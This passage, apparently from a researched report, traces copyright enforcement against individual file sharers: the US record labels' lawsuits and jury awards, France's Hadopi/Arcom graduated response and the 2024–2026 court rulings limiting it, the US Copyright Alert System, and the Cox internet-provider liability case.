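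Thomas-Rasset argued that the same rate would produce an absurd award of $9.25 million for 1,000 songs. The judges answered that a jury faced with 1,000 songs might well have chosen a lower rate, and that they would consider such an award if one arose. In December 2012 her lawyers asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Constitution sets any limit on damages for downloading music (Camara and Nesson, 2012, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*), but the $222,000 award stood.

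The three juries heard largely the same story, but the highest award was almost nine times the lowest. Congress had given them a range of damages whose maximum is 200 times its minimum, with no formula for choosing an amount. Defendants considering a trial could not predict how much they would owe if they lost, which made a fixed settlement even more attractive.

### Joel Tenenbaum

Tenenbaum was a heavier and more persistent file sharer. He began with Napster in 1999, moved to other networks when it closed, and admitted sharing as many as 5,000 songs. In 2004 he had 1,153 songs available on Kazaa. His father told him to stop, and his college warned students every year that they could owe $150,000 per infringement. The labels wrote to him in September 2005 that "copyright theft is not a victimless crime" and offered to settle before they sued, but he continued sharing files for two more years.

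The labels sued him in August 2007. At first he denied knowing about file-sharing software on his computer and suggested that a foster child, a house guest, burglars or his sisters might have used it. On the witness stand he admitted everything, and Judge Nancy Gertner ruled that he had infringed all 30 copyrights. The jury had to decide only what he should pay and whether he had infringed wilfully, and it found that he had.

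Gertner cut the award to a tenth because she thought it unconstitutionally large. In 2011 the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, reversed her in *Sony BMG Music v. Tenenbaum*, in an opinion by Chief Judge Lynch. It held that she should first have considered a remittitur, as Davis had done, because courts avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on another ground. The court restored the full award and sent the case back. It also remarked that Congress might wish to look at how the law applied to such cases. The Supreme Court declined to hear Tenenbaum's appeal on the remittitur question in 2012 (ABA Journal, *1st Circuit upholds $675K award against Tenenbaum in long-running RIAA file-sharing case*).

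Gertner had retired by then, and her successor on the case, Judge Rya Zobel, found no reason to reduce the award. Tenenbaum appealed again. He estimated that he had cost the labels at most $450, the price of 30 albums at $15 each, and argued that the award was 1,500 times the harm. The First Circuit unanimously rejected this comparison in *Sony BMG Music, et al v. Tenenbaum*, an opinion by Judge Howard (2013). Howard cited the 1919 railway case, in which two passengers were overcharged 66 cents and each won $75. The Supreme Court had held there that a legislature may base such a penalty on the wrong done to the public rather than on the plaintiff's loss.

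Both appeals courts thus accepted that damages could be set high to deter others. However, both defendants had ignored warnings and given false or shifting accounts, and the First Circuit relied on that conduct. The cases show how much a jury could make a determined file sharer pay, but they are a poor guide to what an ordinary defendant, with a few hundred songs and no history of warnings, would have owed.

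### Does offering a file count as distributing it?

The instruction that led Davis to order a second trial concerned a dispute that arose throughout the campaign. American copyright law gives the owner the exclusive right to distribute copies to the public. The labels argued that people infringed this right as soon as they put a song in a shared folder where strangers could take it. Defendants argued that nobody had distributed anything until someone received a copy. This mattered because the labels could seldom prove that anyone had. MediaSentry, for example, had no direct evidence that anyone else had copied Thomas-Rasset's files.

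Trial courts in Pennsylvania and Texas accepted the labels' view, while those in Arizona and Massachusetts rejected it. In March 2008, after two years, a New York judge ruled on Denise Barker's challenge, holding that distribution meant the same as publication, which the law defines to include some offers to distribute copies. The ruling allowed the labels' case to continue, and Barker settled for $756 for each of eight songs, according to *Year in Review* (2008), a researcher's summary of that year's rulings.

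The labels had the most difficulty when the defendant did not appear. In August 2007 Judge Rudi Brewster in San Diego refused a default judgment because the complaint, which the labels had used in all their cases, contained only "boilerplate" speculation. The labels filed a new version there without the charge of making songs available. Judges in New York and Connecticut also refused default judgments, and these refusals threatened a cheap way of winning cases against people who never replied.

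Whether just offering songs for download was an infringement mattered less at a full trial. Davis told the second Thomas-Rasset jury that distributing songs to other users was an infringement and did not mention merely offering them. The labels presented substantially the same evidence, and the jury found against Thomas-Rasset again. The labels could also rely on the downloading, which is itself an infringement. Jeffrey Howell, the Arizona defendant, won the argument over shared folders but still lost his case and owed $40,850, because he had wiped his hard drive after the court ordered him to preserve it.

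In 2012 the Eighth Circuit ordered Thomas-Rasset not to make the labels' songs available, whether or not the law normally prohibited this, because she had shown that she was likely to infringe again. The labels then had every remedy they had asked for, so the court declined to rule on the meaning of distribution, though a ruling would have settled the question for its region.

### Cases that collapsed

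The labels did drop cases when a defendant held out and the evidence pointed to someone else. Tanya Andersen, a disabled single mother, countersued in September 2005 for deceptive business practices and invasion of privacy, among other claims. The labels later dropped their suit for lack of evidence, and the court awarded her $107,951 in legal fees. By fighting the suit, she had risked paying those fees herself, and they were about 30 times the average settlement.

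Several other cases failed because the labels had sued a parent for what someone else in the home might have done. EFF's *RIAA v. The People*, its 2007 account of the campaign, describes how the labels dropped their suit against Foster after a year and a half and then sued her 20-year-old daughter. They also withdrew their case against Candy Chan and sued her 14-year-old daughter. The case against Chan's daughter ended when the labels refused to follow the judge's order to pay for a guardian to represent her. Patricia Santangelo, a mother of five, blamed the file sharing on a friend of her children. The labels' case against her ended in April 2007, but they had also sued two of her children.

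EFF had no figures for how often cases collapsed. In these examples, the labels learned they had sued the wrong member of a household only because the subscriber fought back.

### The announcement of December 2008

On 19 December 2008 the RIAA said that it had stopped suing people for sharing music, apart from cases already under way. It had filed no new lawsuits and sent no new warnings since August. Bainwol said the campaign had taught the public that file sharing was illegal, and told the Associated Press that the labels could now "replace one form of deterrent with another form of deterrent".

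The labels had practical reasons too. Their legal costs had exceeded the money from settlements. Rolling Stone's *RIAA's Gaze Turns From Users to ISPs in Piracy Fight* (2008) quoted an unnamed source at a major label as saying that "legally the ground is getting shakier". Three months earlier, Davis had thrown out the verdict in the labels' only jury trial so far and urged Congress to lower the penalties for people who copied without a profit motive.

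Defence lawyers disputed the claim that the suits had stopped. Beckerman called it "a lie" in Intellectual Property Watch's *RIAA to scale down US copyright litigation* (2008) and said the labels had just started hundreds of new cases. The technology news site Techdirt (2009) quoted a letter in which the RIAA told Congress that it had "discontinued initiating new lawsuits in August", and accused the RIAA of a publicity stunt.

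The disagreement was mostly about whether a lawsuit counted as new if the labels had already begun pursuing the defendant. An RIAA spokeswoman said the recent filings were against people whom the association had begun to pursue before August, according to All About Jazz's *RIAA qualifies statement on no new copyright lawsuits*. Copyrights & Campaigns (2009), a blog more sympathetic to the labels, likewise described most of the filings as John Doe cases that the labels had refiled under the defendants' real names. The two George Washington cases fit this account, since the labels sued in December 2008 over addresses they had recorded in 2007.

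The RIAA planned to work through internet providers instead of suing. When it found someone offering music, it would email the provider, which would forward the notice or tell the customer to stop. Customers who continued would get one or two more warnings, perhaps with a slower connection, and the provider might then cut them off. The RIAA would no longer ask for the customer's name, so it would not need a subpoena. It kept the right to sue especially heavy file sharers and people who ignored repeated warnings.

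Notices were also much cheaper to produce. Bainwol said the association had sent more of them in a few months than in the previous five years of lawsuits. The office of Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, was helping to negotiate a wider agreement with the large providers. The RIAA said some providers had agreed in principle, but it would not name them.

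## Warnings from a state agency: France's graduated response

While the RIAA was asking American providers to pass on its warnings in 2008, the French government was preparing a similar system run by the state. Parliament adopted it in 2009 and created an agency to operate it, the Haute Autorité pour la diffusion des œuvres et la protection des droits sur internet. Both the agency and the law became known as Hadopi. Rights holders would report IP addresses to the agency, which would get the subscribers' names from their internet providers, without a lawsuit, and send the warnings.

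### The power the agency lost

Under the version of the law that Parliament first passed, the agency could also cut off a subscriber's internet connection for two months to a year after repeated infringements, and the subscriber could not sign up with another provider during that time. A judge would review the case only if the subscriber appealed.

The Constitutional Council, which checks French laws against the constitution, struck out this power on 10 June 2009, before the law took effect. One reason was freedom of expression. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 protects the free communication of ideas, and the Council held that this now included the freedom to go online. Parliament could restrict that freedom to protect copyright, but only a court, not an administrative agency, could decide who lost their connection.

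The Council also found that the rules violated the presumption of innocence, because they presumed subscribers guilty and made them prove otherwise. A subscriber was liable if someone used their connection for infringement, unless they could show, for example, that an intruder had broken into it.

The agency could still warn people but could no longer punish them. *Hadopi n'est pas le terminus* (Wery, 2009) called what remained an "amputated" law. That September, Parliament passed a second law that gave criminal courts the power to disconnect people.

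### An offence that does not require finding the sharer

French law already made copyright infringement a crime, but a prosecutor had to prove who had committed it, and an IP address identifies only the subscriber. The 2009 law therefore requires everyone with an internet connection to make sure that nobody uses it to infringe copyright, so the state can punish subscribers for failing to do this without proving who downloaded the file. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group that has fought the system since the first parliamentary debates, also writes in *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026) that the state created this duty because it could not verify that the subscriber was the downloader.

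Breaking the duty once is not an offence. A decree of June 2010 created a minor offence called "négligence caractérisée", or gross negligence, which has three elements. The subscriber must have failed, without a legitimate reason, to secure the connection or to take care in doing so. The agency must already have told the subscriber to secure it, in a warning with a provable date. And someone must have used the connection to infringe copyright again within a year of that warning. A prosecutor therefore cannot bring the charge unless the agency has first warned the subscriber.

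Under the French offence, a prosecutor does not have to show who shared the file. This removes the largest source of error in the earlier example of 1,000 addresses, where providers supplied 800 names. Of those people, 521 had shared the film and 224 were subscribers whose connection someone else had used. The offence makes those 224 proper targets too, which raises the share of usable names from 65 to 93 percent. The other 55 would still be wrongly accused, because their connection had shared nothing or the provider had confused them with another customer. The rates in the example are assumptions, but the offence would have a similar effect wherever shared homes cause most of the mistakes.

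In September 2012, a court in Belfort, in eastern France, issued the first conviction under the graduated response. It fined a tradesman €150 for failing to secure his connection, although his wife told the court that she had downloaded the songs. Her statement would have been a defence for him in an American court, but it did not help him in France because he was the subscriber and the agency had warned him.

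The offence also addressed part of the Constitutional Council's objection, since courts now decided the cases and subscribers were accused only of their own carelessness. In exchange, the state accepted a much smaller penalty. The maximum fine is €1,500, or €3,000 for a repeat offence, however many works the person shared. An American defendant who lost a case over 24 songs owed at least $18,000.

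### From a report to a courtroom

The procedure has stayed much the same since Parliament merged Hadopi with the broadcasting regulator to form Arcom, which took over on 1 January 2022. *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2026), a ruling by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, sets out the steps.

A case begins with a report, usually from a trade body or a collecting society, which gathers royalties for authors or performers. France's national film centre can also send reports, a prosecutor can pass on information, and a rights holder can submit a bailiff's record of an infringement. The report includes the IP address, the work and the file name. Arcom then asks the internet provider for the subscriber's name, postal address, email address and telephone number. Only one designated member of Arcom and a group of sworn officials may handle these cases, and the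 law binds them to secrecy.

After the first report, Arcom emails the subscriber a "recommendation", the legal name for a warning. In it, Arcom reminds the subscriber of the duty to secure the connection, tells them to comply and lists the possible penalties. If a new infringement occurs within six months, Arcom can send a second recommendation with the same content, but it must use a signed-for letter or another method that proves the date the recommendation was presented.

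If another infringement occurs within a year of the second recommendation, Arcom sends another signed-for letter, telling the subscriber that prosecution could follow. The responsible member of Arcom then decides whether to refer the case to the public prosecutor. According to Rees (2026), in *Hadopi : Matignon attaqué pour n’avoir pas respecté une décision de justice*, the prosecutor can send the case to the police court, which tries minor offences.

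These time limits favour people who share only occasionally. A subscriber who received a first warning on 20 January would risk a second one only for infringements up to 20 July. A monitoring firm would have to find and report the same household again within those six months, possibly under a new IP address. Somebody who shared one film in January and another in September would never reach the second stage.

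Most people who receive a first warning are never referred to a prosecutor. In 2025 Arcom sent 79,188 first warnings and referred 1,338 cases, according to KultureGeek's *Hadopi et piratage : le Conseil d’État retoque la réponse graduée*, which took the figures from the regulator. First warnings were down 36 percent from 2024, when Arcom must have sent about 124,000. Because up to 18 months can pass between the first warning and the last infringement that counts, some of the 2025 referrals began with warnings from 2024. Comparing the 2025 referrals with each year's first warnings suggests roughly one referral for every 60 to 90 warnings. Convictions are fewer still, since prosecutors can drop cases and courts can acquit.

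Even in this year of decline, the agency contacted more than twice as many subscribers as the American labels pursued in their five-year campaign. A warning costs the sender far less than a lawsuit, although the fines never came close to covering the agency's budget. Most recipients lost nothing, whereas Americans who received a demand from the labels usually paid several thousand dollars.

### The one disconnection order

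The second law of 2009 let a judge disconnect a subscriber for up to a month for gross negligence, on top of the fine. A judge could also disconnect people convicted of copyright infringement itself for up to a year. In either case, the provider had to keep telephone and television services running if the customer had bought them in the same package, and the customer had to keep paying for the suspended connection.

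Courts used the penalty for gross negligence once. In June 2013 a court in Montreuil, near Paris, fined a man €600 and ordered his internet access suspended for 15 days. The government repealed the penalty by decree on 8 July. A cultural policy review that it had commissioned had recommended the repeal in May, before the Montreuil order.

After the repeal, a subscriber who ignored every warning faced only a fine. Judges could still disconnect people for copyright infringement, but only with proof that the accused had copied or shared the files. The graduated response had been designed to avoid needing that proof.

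### The challenge to the agency's database

The system next faced a challenge under privacy law. In 2019 La Quadrature du Net and three associations linked to non-profit internet providers asked the Conseil d'État to overturn the prime minister's refusal to repeal a decree of 5 March 2010, the legal basis for the agency's database. The database holds the reports about each IP address together with the subscriber's identity and contact details.

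The case went first to the Constitutional Council, because the associations also objected to the law that allowed the agency to demand "all documents" it needed. The Council restricted this access in 2020. *Hadopi law (2009–2026)* (2026), an article by La Quadrature du Net on the website of EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, calls the decision a "first partial victory". La Quadrature du Net had at first thought that the decision would end the system, but the agency could still obtain names and contact details, which were all it needed to send warnings.

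The associations then returned to the Conseil d'État with an argument based on European law. A 2002 EU directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, and the EU's Court of Justice had held that authorities generally need approval from a court or an independent body before they obtain data about those communications. Hadopi asked providers for names without anyone else's approval. The judicial officer who advised the Conseil d'État acknowledged that the case raised "the question of the very existence" of Hadopi.

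On 5 July 2021 the Conseil d'État rejected several of the associations' other arguments and sent three questions to the Court of Justice. It first asked whether collecting a subscriber's name matched to an IP address required prior approval. If so, it asked whether an authority could still collect such names without approval, given that a name and address are not very sensitive. If not, it asked whether a lighter check would be enough, perhaps an automated one supervised by an independent unit inside the agency. The Conseil d'État worried that a check on every subscriber would make the agency's work impossible.

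### The European court's limit of two

The Court of Justice ruled largely in the French government's favour on 30 April 2024, in case C-470/21. It held that a country may require internet providers to keep all their customers' IP addresses to fight crime in general, including minor offences. It also held that a copyright agency may learn which subscriber had an address without asking a judge each time, because a name alone reveals little about a person's private life.

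The court was concerned about officials linking a subscriber's name to the titles of the works. An official can learn very little from one film title, but a good deal from a list of titles linked to the same person. Musset (2026), in *Piratage : le gouvernement laisse traîner une décision de justice*, gives sexual orientation as an example of what an official could infer. The danger grows each time the agency identifies the same subscriber, so the court ruled that an agency may only twice, on its own authority, link a person's identity to the works they are suspected of sharing. The third time, it needs prior permission from a court or an independent administrative body, except in a justified emergency.

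The court also ruled that the body giving this permission must be separate from the agency requesting the data and able to weigh the interests on both sides, and that the check cannot be fully automatic. Although Arcom is an independent authority, it cannot approve its own requests.

Other conditions apply from the first warning. Providers must store each category of data, such as names and IP addresses, separately in a secure system, and may connect them only by a method that preserves this separation. A public authority other than the one that wants the data must regularly inspect this arrangement. Officials may not trace which websites a subscriber visits, or disclose what the subscriber shared, except to bring the case to a prosecutor. An independent body must also periodically check the agency's database, including how reliably it detects infringements.

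La Quadrature du Net regarded this judgment as a defeat on the principle, because the court had accepted that an agency could identify internet users without prior approval. But the court allowed this only twice per user, and in the French system the third identification is the one that leads to prosecution.

### What the ruling of 30 April 2026 stops

The Conseil d'État applied these answers exactly two years later and found the French decree unlawful in two respects. First, the decree let Arcom record data that providers might have stored improperly. The culture minister said that the four main providers already kept their data separately, but no French law required them to do so for the purpose of fighting ordinary offences. Second, Arcom's officials could identify a subscriber a third time without the required approval.

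The court ordered the prime minister to repeal the decree to the extent that it broke these rules. It refused the minister's request for twelve months to write replacement rules, because a national court can delay the effect of a ruling based on EU law only in cases of pressing necessity, and the judges saw none. They did not set a daily penalty for failing to comply.

The court also said that, in the meantime, Arcom may still identify subscribers to send a first or second warning, but only if it has established that the provider stored the data separately. It may not identify anyone a third time. Combined with the time limits in the law, these rules leave Arcom in the following position.

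| Stage | What triggers it | What happens | Position since 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | A reported infringement | Email | Allowed if the provider stored the data properly |
| Second warning | Another infringement within six months | Signed-for letter or similar | Allowed on the same condition |
| Notice of possible prosecution | Another infringement within a year of the second warning | Signed-for letter | Stopped until an independent body can approve the third identification |
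| Referral and fine | Arcom's decision to refer the case, then a prosecutor's decision to pursue it | A fine of up to €1,500 | Stopped for new cases that depend on a third identification |

The ruling's exception for serious crime applies only when the facts may amount to counterfeiting, the French legal term for copyright infringement, and may also count as serious crime. An ordinary user who shared a few films would probably not meet the second condition. Two summaries can make the exception seem broader than it is. The Conseil d'État's own English summary, *Protecting copyright from piracy*, gives counterfeiting as an example of a serious offence, and Blocman (2026), in *Graduated response mechanism designed to combat online piracy of protected works*, links the exception to the articles that define counterfeiting. The exception also only frees Arcom from checking how the provider stored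 the data. It does not allow a third identification, because the permission to identify subscribers without approval covers only the two warnings, whatever the offence.

La Quadrature du Net concluded that the system was "stalled" and that Arcom now ran "a giant spam machine". This is fair for the last stage, since Arcom can no longer take new cases to a prosecutor in the usual way, but less accurate for the earlier ones. La Quadrature du Net itself reports that Orange, SFR, Free and Bouygues Telecom told the minister that they store the data separately, so Arcom may be able to keep warning many subscribers once it has verified this. The group also associates the registered letter with the third identification, but the law provides for a signed-for letter at the second warning, which Arcom may still send.

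The warnings have lost most of their threat. The law still requires each one to tell the subscriber the possible penalties, but Arcom currently has no lawful way to complete the steps that lead to a fine. The duty to secure a connection and the offence of gross negligence remain in force, because the associations challenged only the decree on the database.

### Whether a new decree could restore the last stage

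To repair the system, the government would have to require providers to store the data separately and choose a body to approve identifying the same person a third time. A small team could probably review all these cases. Arcom referred 1,338 cases in 2025, or about five per working day, although it must have identified more people a third time than it referred. When the Conseil d'État earlier feared an impossible workload, it was considering checks on every subscriber.

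A greater obstacle is the limit on what the reviewing body could approve. According to the ruling, it must refuse any request that would let Arcom draw precise conclusions about a person's private life, unless the evidence points to serious crime. Gross negligence is a minor offence, so approval would depend on whether three sets of titles allow such conclusions. Arcom might get approval for a subscriber who had shared three popular action films but not for one who had shared three films on a sensitive theme.

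The court's English summary is stricter than the wording of the ruling. According to the summary, the body should refuse access whenever the evidence gives no grounds for suspecting serious crime. On that reading, no new decree could bring back prosecutions for gross negligence, because the offence is never serious. A government that wanted to revive the last stage would presumably rely on the wording of the ruling instead.

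By 10 September 2026, more than four months after the ruling, the government had neither repealed the unlawful provisions nor published a replacement decree. Rees reported that day that the four associations had gone back to the Conseil d'État to ask it to force the government to comply, and that their action could be expensive for the state.

### From subscribers to websites

Arcom had begun to rely on other methods before the ruling. Arcom's *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025), a study for the National Assembly, defends the graduated response as a way of educating users but concedes that it now has less effect, since far fewer people use peer-to-peer networks. Arcom puts them at 2 percent of internet users. Rights holders cannot see who watches illegal streaming sites, so Arcom cannot send those viewers warnings.

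Since the 2021 reform, the agency has therefore concentrated on blocking websites. A rights holder obtains a court order against an illegal site, and when a copy appears under another name, Arcom can ask internet providers to block that too. Arcom's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) counts 838 such web addresses in 2024, compared with 549 in 2023, as well as 3,797 services that illegally showed sports events. Blocking doesn't require identifying viewers, so it avoids the privacy limits that stopped the last stage of the warnings.

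Users can get around the blocks with a VPN, which lets them appear to be in another country, or by changing the service their device uses to look up web addresses. Some also move to services that are harder to block. Legouge (2026), in *La fréquentation des sites pirates chute de 70 %*, reported that illegal internet television subscriptions were gaining ground while visits to pirate sites fell. Blocking also doesn't remove the films people have already downloaded.

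## Warnings under a private contract: the US Copyright Alert System and the liability of internet providers

The RIAA's 2008 negotiations with internet providers led to an agreement in July 2011, when the American film and music industries signed a contract with five large providers: AT&T, Verizon, Comcast, Time Warner Cable and Cablevision. The providers promised to warn customers whose connections appeared in reports of illegal file sharing, and to impose mild penalties on those who ignored the warnings. The parties named this the Copyright Alert System, and the press nicknamed it "six strikes".

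A private contract, *Memorandum of Understanding* (2011), created the system without an act of Congress, and no court or state agency ran it. The RIAA and its film counterpart, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), sent a provider a notice with the IP address, date and time of an alleged infringement. The provider matched the address to an account and sent the subscriber an alert without telling the rights holder whose account it was. Rights holders therefore did not have to identify subscribers, and Verizon, which had once fought the RIAA in court to avoid naming two customers, could take part without naming any.

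Subscribers could still be sued. Each month the providers gave the two trade bodies an anonymous list of how many alleged infringements each warned account had accumulated. The trade bodies could not identify subscribers from the list, but they could take it to court as grounds for a subpoena.

### Who ran the system

The parties set up the Center for Copyright Information to run the system. Rights holders and providers each paid half of its budget and chose three of the six members of its executive committee. An advisory board of three people, drawn from consumer groups and subject experts, could make recommendations but had no vote.

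The contract addressed the weak evidence behind many earlier notices. The trade bodies had to use monitoring methods designed to show that someone had uploaded, downloaded or offered the file, and to concentrate on complete or nearly complete works. An independent expert reviewed these methods and the providers' methods for matching addresses to accounts. If the expert found a monitoring method fundamentally unreliable, the trade body could not send notices based on it until the problem was fixed. But the expert's findings were confidential, so outsiders could not check how well this safeguard worked.

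The system covered only peer-to-peer sharing over wired home connections, which left out streaming sites and mobile phones. Each provider agreed to handle only a set number of notices per month, and could temporarily stop if it received too many notices or too many calls from annoyed customers. Two consumer groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Public Knowledge, cautiously welcomed the agreement but said it would need "close ongoing scrutiny" to avoid unfair consequences for users (1709 Blog, 2011).

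### The six alerts

The parties had planned to start in 2011 and 2012, but the first alerts went out in February 2013. Each provider ran its own version of the same sequence.

| Tier | Alerts | What the subscriber had to do or face |
|---|---|---|
| Educational | 1 and 2 | Read a message about the alleged infringement, legal sources of films and music, and the penalties that could follow |
| Acknowledgement | 3 and 4 | Confirm receipt, for example by clicking through a page that blocked normal browsing |
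| Mitigation | 5 and 6 | Confirm receipt, then accept a temporary penalty or ask for a review |

A subscriber who clicked through the third or fourth alert agreed to stop any infringement, or to tell other people in the household to stop, but did not admit to having shared anything.

With the fifth alert, the provider announced a specific penalty and applied it 14 calendar days or 10 business days later. It could choose from several measures:

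- slowing the connection, for example to between 256 and 640 kilobits per second, which was too slow for most video;
- moving the customer temporarily to its cheapest broadband service;
- sending the customer's browser to a fixed page until they phoned the provider or completed a short course on copyright;
- restricting internet access for a "reasonable period" of the provider's choosing.

The provider did not have to use any measure that would disable internet telephone service, email, television or medical monitoring. It could also waive the penalty once for each account and send a final warning instead. After the waiver, the contract required it to apply one of the milder measures. *ISPs, movie, music, TV groups in copyright deal* (2011), a news report on the announcement, noted that the providers had no obligation to take punitive action, which is true of disconnection but not of the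 milder measures.

After the sixth alert, the provider applied the same penalty or another from the list. It could then send more alerts and apply more penalties, or stop. If it stopped, it only had to keep counting the notices it received about the account, in case a rights holder decided to sue.

The contract did not require any provider to close an account. Every alert told the subscriber that the provider might suspend or terminate service in some circumstances, but a footnote to the contract described these references as purely informational.

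After each alert, the provider had to wait seven days before sending another that counted toward the next tier, to give the subscriber time to stop. A household whose connection appeared in new notices every week could thus receive its fifth alert 28 days after the first, and the provider could slow its connection two weeks later.

Occasional sharers also had to wait longer for a clean record than in France, where a second warning was possible only within six months of the first. American providers cleared a record only after 12 months without a notice, so someone who shared one film in January and another in September would have received a second alert.

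### Paying for a review

A subscriber who had received a fifth or sixth alert could ask an independent lawyer to review it and the earlier ones. The fee was $35, though some subscribers could get it reduced or waived, and anyone who won on at least one alert got it back. Requesting a review suspended the penalty, and the reviewer normally kept the subscriber's name from the rights holder.

The contract allowed six defences. The subscriber could argue that the provider or the monitoring firm had identified the wrong account, that the file was not the work named, that the owner had authorised the copying, that the copying was fair use (a limited exception in American copyright law), or that the work dated from before 1923. The sixth was that somebody outside the household had used the connection without the subscriber's knowledge.

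The rules favoured the rights holder. The reviewer presumed that the automated monitoring systems worked correctly unless the independent expert had found otherwise. There was no hearing. The subscriber had to offer a defence for every work listed in an alert, because one valid accusation was normally enough to uphold the alert. Subscribers could normally use the defence that an outsider had used their connection only once, because the parties expected them to secure their wireless routers afterwards.

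The defence also did not cover sharing by anyone who lived in the home or had come as a guest. A parent whose teenager had shared a film therefore had no defence, even with proof that the teenager had done it. Like the French offence of gross negligence, the system held subscribers responsible for other people in their homes. The penalty was correspondingly small, a slower connection that affected everyone who used it.

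### The first ten months

The Center for Copyright Information published its first results in 2014 in a report, "Phase One and Beyond". Its press release, *CCI Provides First Copyright Alert System Progress Report Highlighting Initial Accomplishments*, described the launch as "smooth and successful". Rights holders had sent more than two million notices in ten months, according to Next TV's *ISPs on P2P Alert*, and providers had turned about 1.3 million of them into alerts. The Center expected to double the number of notices.

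BGR reported that those alerts went to 722,820 accounts, or about 1.8 alerts per account. The system had reached about 20 times as many households in under a year as the labels had pursued people in their five-year campaign.

Alerts became less common at each tier. Copyright and Technology's *Copyright Alert System Releases First Year Results* (2014) gives 72.39 percent at the educational tier, 20.05 percent at the acknowledgement tier and 7.56 percent at the mitigation tier. The last figure is a share of alerts, though BGR reported that only 8 percent of users had reached that tier. It represents about 98,000 alerts. Almost 14 percent of warned accounts reached the mitigation tier if each account there received one alert at that tier, or about 7 percent if each received two.

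The Center believed the small number of accounts in the last tier showed that the alerts were deterring people. This is plausible for some subscribers, but the figures don't distinguish them from those who had not reached that tier yet. Many accounts must have received their first alert late in the ten months. Other subscribers may have kept sharing without appearing in another notice, or switched to a service that the monitoring firms could not see.

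Copyright and Technology compared the figures with those from France, where 90.80 percent of the warnings in 2013 were first warnings and only 0.03 percent were at the third stage. It inferred that the threat of harsher punishment worked better. The different time limits could also explain the gap. A French household received a second warning only if someone reported it again within six months, and reached the third stage only if it infringed again within a year of that warning. An American household could receive an alert every week, and its record lasted until it had gone a full year without a notice. More Americans would therefore have reached later stages even if people in both countries had reacted to warnings in the same way.

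Next TV's *CAS* reports that subscribers asked for only 265 reviews and that the reviewers found no "false positives". Subscribers could not request a review until the fifth alert, so the 265 reviews should be compared with the 98,000 alerts at the mitigation tier rather than with all 1.3 million alerts. About one in 370 mitigation-tier alerts led to a review. Few people would pay $35 and prepare a defence to avoid a temporary slowdown, so the low number is weak evidence about how many alerts were wrong. The finding on false positives is also limited, because a subscriber could win on the ground that a stranger had used the connection, without showing any error in the monitoring.

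### The end in January 2017

The parties kept the system running for about 18 months after the contract's initial four-year term ended in July 2015, then announced in January 2017 that they were closing it. The official account was that the system had succeeded in educating many people about copyright and legal sources of films and music. But the MPAA, the film industry's trade association, said the system could not deal with persistent infringers, who kept sharing files after repeated warnings.

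Both statements are consistent with the system's design. Most alerts were educational, and most accounts probably received only one or two. After the sixth alert, however, the contract let each provider decide whether to impose further penalties on someone who kept sharing. The contract also ruled out any duty to disconnect users, so the film industry was complaining about a limit that its own trade body had accepted in 2011.

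The claim about education is harder to check. Under the contract, the Center was supposed to calculate each year the share of subscribers who stopped receiving alerts at each stage. It had to keep the underlying records confidential unless a majority of its executive committee agreed to publish them. Even that share would not have shown whether people had stopped copying or were only copying where the monitoring firms could not detect it.

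### The rule on repeat infringers

Rights holders could also pressure providers by suing them for keeping persistent infringers as customers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives internet providers a legal shield, known as a safe harbour, only if they adopt and "reasonably implement" a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.

A provider that fails to meet this condition loses the protection but does not break the law by that failure alone. A rights holder can then try to prove that the provider is secondarily liable for its subscribers' infringement. Two kinds of secondary liability mattered in these cases. A company was liable for contributory infringement, as lower courts then understood it, if it knew about someone else's infringement and materially contributed to it. It was liable for vicarious infringement if it profited directly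 from the infringement and failed to use its power to stop it.

Internet providers risked far larger sums than individuals who were sued, because a provider could owe statutory damages for every work that its subscribers had shared. Cox Enterprises, the parent company of the provider Cox, spent more than $15 million defending and settling one suit over its users' downloads, according to Law360's *Cox, Insurers Battle For Early Win In Media Coverage Suit*.

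Joining the Copyright Alert System did not protect a provider from such a claim. The contract expressly left open whether a participating provider had a reasonable termination policy. The labels later sued Verizon, one of the five participants, for $2.6 billion.

### From 163,148 notices to a billion-dollar verdict

Cox, which has about six million subscribers, was not part of the alert system. Its contract forbade customers to distribute copyrighted material, and it had its own policy for responding to complaints. A firm working for the labels sent it 163,148 infringement notices over about two years. Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy* reports that Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, or about one for every 5,100 notices. Some subscribers must have received many notices, so Cox probably disconnected a larger share of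 accused subscribers than this ratio suggests, but still a very small one.

More than 50 labels, including units of Sony, Universal and Warner, sued Cox in federal court in Virginia in 2018. They argued that Cox was liable for its customers' infringement because it had known from the notices which accounts kept infringing and had continued to take those customers' money. Cox could not rely on the safe harbour because the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, had ruled in an earlier case that Cox's termination policy was not reasonable.

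In 2019 a jury found that Cox was liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement of more than 10,000 works and had acted wilfully. It awarded the labels $1 billion, or just under $100,000 per work. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who had shared songs herself, ultimately owed $9,250 per song.

The Fourth Circuit reversed part of the verdict in 2024. It held that Cox was not vicariously liable because customers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed, so Cox had not profited directly from infringement. It upheld the finding of contributory infringement, reasoning that a company is culpable if it keeps supplying a connection to someone it knows will use it to infringe. It also ordered a new trial on damages, which Cox told the Supreme Court could end in a verdict of as much as $1.5 billion.

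Cox's main practical argument was that disconnection punishes the wrong people. Newsmax's *Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026) quotes Cox's warning that the labels' position would cut off "entire households, coffee shops, hospitals, universities" because one unidentified person had allegedly used the connection to infringe. A notice identifies only a connection, so disconnecting it affects everyone who shares it. The labels replied that if Cox won, providers could ignore repeated infringement.

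### The Supreme Court's reversal

The Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025 and ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. All nine justices agreed on the result. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A rights holder can prove this intent in two ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

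One way is to show that the company induced infringement, as Grokster had done by courting Napster's former users. The other is to show that the company tailored its service to infringement, meaning a service with no substantial lawful use. The second test comes from a 1984 case in which the Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, because people also used them lawfully to record programmes and watch them later.

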